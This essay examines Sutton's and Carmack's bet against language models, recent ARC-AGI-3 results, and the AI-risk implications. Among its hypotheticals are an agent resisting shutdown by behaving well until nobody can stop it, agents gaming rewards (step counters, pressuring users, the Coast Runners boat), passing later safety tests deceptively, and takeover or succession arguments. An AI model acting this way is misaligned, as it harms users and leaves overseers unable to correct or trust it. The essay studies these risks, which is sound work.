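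The best evidence on how much a model can learn from its context comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, explains that players get no instructions and aren't told the goal. A model has to try things, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people.

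In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A second setup preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories instead of dropping them. Astra scored 99.9% with this setup, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. It wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to track the game and plan its moves. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the second kind of setup.

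OpenAI had found in July that memory made a large difference to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was losing its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. It also lost its oldest moves once the record grew long enough. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

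Astra's result is awkward for both Sutton and Carmack. Sutton had told Patel that LLMs do not adjust to surprises, but Astra had to do so to discover the rules. Carmack had worried that a text-trained model might be able to learn unfamiliar environments, and Astra did, in fewer moves than most people need.

Gary Marcus, who advocates explicit symbols, felt vindicated by Astra's shorthand. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected plenty of failures in open-ended tasks outside the games.

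Astra's success is also weak evidence about lasting learning. Its weights did not change during a game, so if someone deleted the record and restarted the game, Astra would have to rediscover the rules. The games also wait for each move, which Carmack's robot could not count on. A fairer test of lasting learning would be close to Carmack's proposed benchmark of rotating Atari games. An LLM might do well on that by keeping good notes on each game. Adding a page of notes does not damage the others, but the collection keeps growing, and the model has to find and reread the right page every time.

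### The split from Keen

On July 13, 2026, Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen to found Oak Lab. Sutton said that "like Keen" Oak Lab believes in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from experience while the machine is running, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. So the two companies still agree about LLMs. They differ over deep learning, which Sutton called "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas" instead of more tweaks.

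Carmack has more confidence in the existing tools and expects them to carry over to AGI. In his 2025 talk notes for Keen Technologies, he mentions "some healthy differences of opinion" with Sutton, one of which was over storing past experience. Oak Lab's algorithms store none, as Sutton prefers. This saves the computation needed to replay old data but gives up the best-known protection against forgetting.

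Oak Lab's first published research is about noise. Much of what an agent senses is unpredictable, like the flicker of leaves in a camera image. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts all the weights after every error, including unavoidable ones, so noise gradually builds up in the weights. In 1992 Sutton published a method called IDBD that gives each weight its own step size. The step size grows when successive corrections move the weight in the same direction and shrinks when they cancel out. Corrections due to noise mostly cancel, so the weights that respond to noise change more slowly.

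NetworkIDBD extends this idea to neural networks. In Oak Lab's tests, it learned the real pattern where stochastic gradient descent was overwhelmed by noise, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. This is useful progress on one of the two cures Sutton proposed, but it is still a long way from an agent that learns for months without forgetting or plans with its own abstractions.

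The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed told Sequoia that this is impossible today, since merely holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more power than that, but he thought it feasible in five to ten years. Sutton's estimate assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months:

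2^(10 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 100

At that rate, an agent that needs 2,000 watts now would need 20 in ten years. Javed believes the right algorithm could already run on less than 2,000 watts. It would have to for him to meet the early end of his range, because five years of doubling would cut the power needed only tenfold.

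## What does the bet imply for AI risk?

Keen does not seem to have published anything on AI safety. Its main public work, the 2025 talk and the Atari robot paper, is about how machines learn. Carmack has discussed safety, but only to give his own views. His fullest statement is in a 2022 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack*, recorded the week he agreed terms for Keen's funding. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and he may have changed his mind since.

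### Carmack's case for waiting

Carmack told Fridman that safety work was "premature" and that he wouldn't put any of his money into it. He did not expect a fast takeoff, meaning a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days, weeks or months. He expected programs that behave like animals to come first, and then something like a toddler with a learning disability, which could still have a favorite TV show and learn from a teacher. He said that stage would be the time to start talking seriously about safety and ethics, and probably not before.

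A toddler-level AI would also be easy to study. Carmack wanted engineers and psychologists to teach it. Unlike ordinary teachers, they could try a different lesson on each of two copies, and go back to an earlier version if a lesson turned out badly. He offered this as a reason to expect quick progress, but it would help with safety too.

He knew the main objection, that the work has to start early because society takes so long to agree on anything, and said, "Maybe that's true."

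Carmack's argument against a fast takeoff rests mostly on hardware. He thought the first human-level AGI would need thousands of graphics chips (GPUs). Even a thousand were hard to rent together in 2022, and data centers take years to build. He had heard of one whose network was wired wrongly and took a month to rewire. So an AGI couldn't multiply overnight. He called it "clearly nonsense" that a program could escape onto the internet and instantly seize other computers, because even a perfect hacker can open only a limited number of connections per second. The program would also depend on particular chips with fast links between them, so it might run at a thousandth of its normal speed if it were spread across a million phones.

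This is a good argument against the idea that an AGI could take over in an afternoon. It is weaker against a takeover that lasts several months, since the AGI could stay in its own data center and work on algorithms that need fewer chips.

Carmack also expected the hardware limit to fade. He guessed that an AGI might cost $1,000 an hour to run at first and $1 an hour within a couple of decades. A thousandfold drop is about ten halvings of the cost, or one every two years:

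2¹⁰ = 1,024

If the saving came entirely from better chips, a system that needs 3,000 GPUs today would need about three. He was even more optimistic in 2023, when he told Dallas Innovates that good enough hardware would be fairly common within a decade. He also thought AGI would very likely arrive in the 2030s, so by his dates the hardware limit may be disappearing around the time AGI arrives, when the limit would be needed.

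Only part of this reasoning depends on Keen being right about LLMs. The hardware argument applies to any large AI system, but the toddler stage assumes that AGI will start out knowing almost nothing. An LLM has been trained on more text than anyone could read before it gets its first task. And if LLMs do lead to AGI, the system's form is already known, so Carmack's advice to wait until it is known becomes a reason to start now.

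### If language models are enough

If LLMs are enough to reach AGI, the danger is also nearer than the bet assumes, because LLMs already help build their successors. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the outside evaluator spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

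The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the judgment.

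METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. This matters for Carmack's argument because a shortage of data centers would slow progress less if better methods can speed it up without them. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Progress at twice the old pace is still far from a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from human-level to far superhuman in a few weeks. But it leaves less time for the debates that Carmack wanted to postpone.

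### If something else is needed

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI modeled on the brain might work, thinks the risk is higher if Keen is right and LLMs stall. He agrees with Carmack and Sutton that AGI will come from a different kind of system, and he finds that prospect terrifying.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet. Once someone does, he thinks AI built on it could go from seemingly irrelevant to far superhuman in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run. He guesses the remaining research would take 0 to 30 person-years. By his account, the same stretch takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence.

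Byrnes's main reason is that a brain-like system would not learn by imitation. Human text quickly gives an LLM much of its ability, but it is unclear how an LLM could go far beyond what people already know. A system without that head start has to work everything out for itself, so it looks unimpressive for most of its development. If it can reach human level this way, he sees no reason for it to stop there. AlphaZero, for example, took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to become much stronger. Developers could also enlarge a brain-like system, speed it up and make copies.

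On Byrnes's view, Carmack's toddler-level system would soon advance beyond that level. He expects training from scratch to adult level to take perhaps a couple of weeks, because developers would have sped up the process while the system was still unimpressive. He concludes that safety work has to be well advanced before the new method looks relevant.

Carmack's expectations fit this worry better than they fit gradual progress. He told Fridman that each of the half-dozen missing insights would probably fit on the back of an envelope. He expects the finished program to have a few tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could write, compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome browser. He reasons from DNA that the instructions for building an intelligence can't be very long, because a person's entire genome holds less than a gigabyte of information and, by his estimate, only about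 40 megabytes of it describe the brain. A program that short would be easy to steal because it would fit on a thumb drive.

If the last of those insights makes the difference, a small team could go from an interesting demonstration to AGI before outsiders noticed. That would leave little time for public debate.

A short program doesn't have to mean sudden progress, though. Carmack pointed out that the core code of GPT-3, an early LLM, is only thousands of lines long, and LLMs have still taken years to reach their present abilities, partly because each generation needed more chips and data. The disagreement is therefore largely about hardware. Carmack argues against a sudden takeoff because he thinks the system would need thousands of GPUs, while Byrnes thinks one gaming GPU would be enough, even for training.

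Both figures are guesses. Byrnes's depends on his unconfirmed views about what the brain computes, and Carmack's on a rough comparison with the best-understood parts of the brain. Sutton and Javed's hopes for Oak Lab are closer to Byrnes's figure. If Javed is right, an agent with a trillion weights could already run on less than 2,000 watts, no more than an electric kettle uses. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups and individuals could then train a superintelligence, and that rules aimed at large data centers would do little to stop them.

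Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. His expectation that LLMs would remain research aids comparable to Google also looks too dismissive now, given METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic. LLMs may well help find the method he fears, and they could make it arrive sooner. Byrnes had already said he wasn't sure it mattered who found it, because the danger he has in mind comes afterward.

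Carmack told Dallas Innovates that AGI is "essentially inevitable" and that his talent is making inevitable things happen sooner. If Byrnes is even partly right, speeding up AGI is a drawback, because it leaves less time to learn how to control it.

### When the reward is wrong

Starting without human text also removes one source of LLMs' safety. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that an LLM picks up ordinary human behavior, including decency, from the writing it learns to predict. It picks up nastier behavior too. A reinforcement learner that starts from nothing has only its reward to shape its behavior.

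Byrnes gives the example of watching a man wait in line for ice cream. An agent can learn from this that waiting in line leads to ice cream, but it will not learn to value fairness. Most people are inclined to follow the norm of waiting in line for its own sake, which Byrnes attributes to social rewards built into the human brain. Nobody yet knows how to write that kind of reward for a machine.

An agent can go wrong even if it learns exactly as intended. In one example of what researchers call specification gaming, a program playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners got a high score by going around in circles instead of following the course. The programmers wanted it to race but had rewarded it for scoring points.

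A different failure, goal misgeneralization, can occur even when the reward is right. The agent makes plans using its value function, whose predictions may be wrong in new situations. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug. The drug would activate the brain's reward system, but their learned judgment is against taking it, and some even take medicine that blocks the drug's effect. This is sensible for a person, but an AI agent that did the equivalent would be interfering with the reward its programmer meant it to pursue.

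Today, programmers deal with such failures by switching the program off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to foresee being switched off. Such an agent could treat shutdown as an obstacle and behave well until nobody could stop it.

In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton proposed a more flexible reward. A neural network would choose which measurements to reward based on the user's goal. If the user wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward to correct mistakes.

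They saw this ability to self-correct as a safety benefit. Silver explained it on a DeepMind podcast with the familiar story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and covers the world with them. He said a system that paid attention to people's distress would change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset them, and might be safer than today's systems. He added that he did not claim to have the answers.

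Byrnes, who quotes both the proposal and the podcast, replies that an agent could game every one of these measurements. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force its user to exercise. An agent rewarded for the user's satisfaction could pressure the user into saying they are satisfied. Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that letting a network choose among them doesn't help if all of them are dangerous.

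The proposal seems reasonable for a weak assistant. Someone who does well in Spanish exams but can't order lunch in Madrid will soon notice and can complain. Byrnes's objection applies once an agent is capable enough to manipulate that feedback. Nobody has built such an agent from experience alone, but it is the kind Silver and Sutton hope for, one that pursues goals over months or years and finds strategies people wouldn't think of. Rewarding an agent only for the next hour's results would be safer, but it would remove much of the agent's ability to make long-term plans. Byrnes thinks a good solution probably exists and is looking for one.

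LLMs do not avoid the problem entirely, because their developers also train them with reinforcement learning. Byrnes said that bad behavior had increased as developers used more reinforcement learning. But in *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that the next kind of AI will have a worse version of the problem, partly because developers have to write its reward in code instead of ordinary language (Byrnes, 2025).

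When Fridman asked whether an AGI would need a fear of death, Carmack doubted it and said that "we will be in control of the reward signals". But he also thought that finding the right overall reward, the one behind curiosity and goal-setting, might be among the half-dozen missing insights. Programmers do control what they reward, but they have less control over how a program earns it, as the burning boat shows.

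### Testing a system that keeps changing

Users of a released LLM get the same weights that the developer tested. Its behavior can still vary with its instructions and notes, but testers can return to the same model if something goes wrong. With continual learning, an agent's weights begin to change as soon as it starts work.

Byrnes points out that an AI might lack a dangerous ability when it is tested and then figure it out later. For example, a company might test an office robot and find that it can't open locked doors. Six months later the robot may have learned how, and the test result would be out of date. If the company put many of these robots in different offices, they would also become different systems, each with its own history.

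Developers could retest the robots periodically, or restore an earlier version, as Carmack suggested for his toddler. But restoring an earlier version erases useful learning along with any harmful change. And the agents Byrnes worries about, which behave well until nobody can stop them, could pass later tests as well as the first.

Fixed weights are not always safer, because a machine that can't adjust to a worn motor or a new building poses its own dangers. In Keen's own experiment, a program trained on one robot did worse on a supposedly identical one.

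Sutton raised a related problem in his interview with Patel. A digital mind could send copies of itself to learn about different things and then merge what they had learned. Sutton warned that this knowledge might contain viruses or "hidden goals" that could change or destroy the mind that absorbed it. He was thinking of the danger to the AI, but the people relying on it would have the same problem, since the merged system might not be the one they had trusted.

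### Sutton on succession

Sutton differs most from the safety researchers over whether people should try to stay in charge. He told Patel that succession is inevitable, meaning that power will pass from people as they are now to AI or to technologically augmented humans. He was speaking for himself throughout the interview, not for Keen.

The argument has four steps. First, no government or organization represents humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

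None of these steps depends on whether LLMs lead to AGI. The second step requires only that some method works. Someone who thinks Sutton is completely wrong about human text could accept the whole argument, and Patel, who expects LLMs to reach AGI first, said he agreed with all four steps.

The argument depends mostly on the last claim. It is plausible when comparing humans with other animals, but much less so among humans, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. An AI far more capable than any person might gain power only if it sought power or if people gave it power. The step about superintelligence is also a prediction about what people will choose. The lack of a world government makes it hard to stop AI research everywhere, but governments that disagree about most things have limited some dangerous technologies.

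Sutton encouraged people to welcome the change. He said people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so building an intelligence would be a great success. Plants, animals and people reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the intelligence they design and will be able to improve it. From the universe's point of view, he said, this shift from reproduction to design ranks with the formation of stars and the beginning of life. He said people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified.

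Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over who controls atom bombs or governments anyway, and that he was open to change because he thought the present state of the world was "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what was coming next.

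Patel then suggested treating AI as good parents treat their children. Such parents try to make their children honest and unwilling to do harm, but don't plan their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop parents from teaching their children. Sutton partly agreed. He said people should try to make the future good, and that any change should be voluntary. He was also wary of people who want to dictate the whole future, because they would come into conflict with one another.

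The wish for voluntary change is hard to reconcile with his first step. If no organization can speak for humanity or make it act together, it is unclear who would protect people who refuse the change. An AI that valued their consent could protect them, but Byrnes says nobody has worked out how to give an AI that value.

Byrnes accuses Sutton of considering only two options: building superintelligence as fast as possible, even if humans die out, or preventing it forever through a worldwide dictatorship. People could also build superintelligence more carefully and try to make it care about them. Byrnes points out that working adults could take everything their elderly parents own but mostly don't want to. He doesn't think Sutton wants humanity to die out, and Sutton has denied arguing for that.
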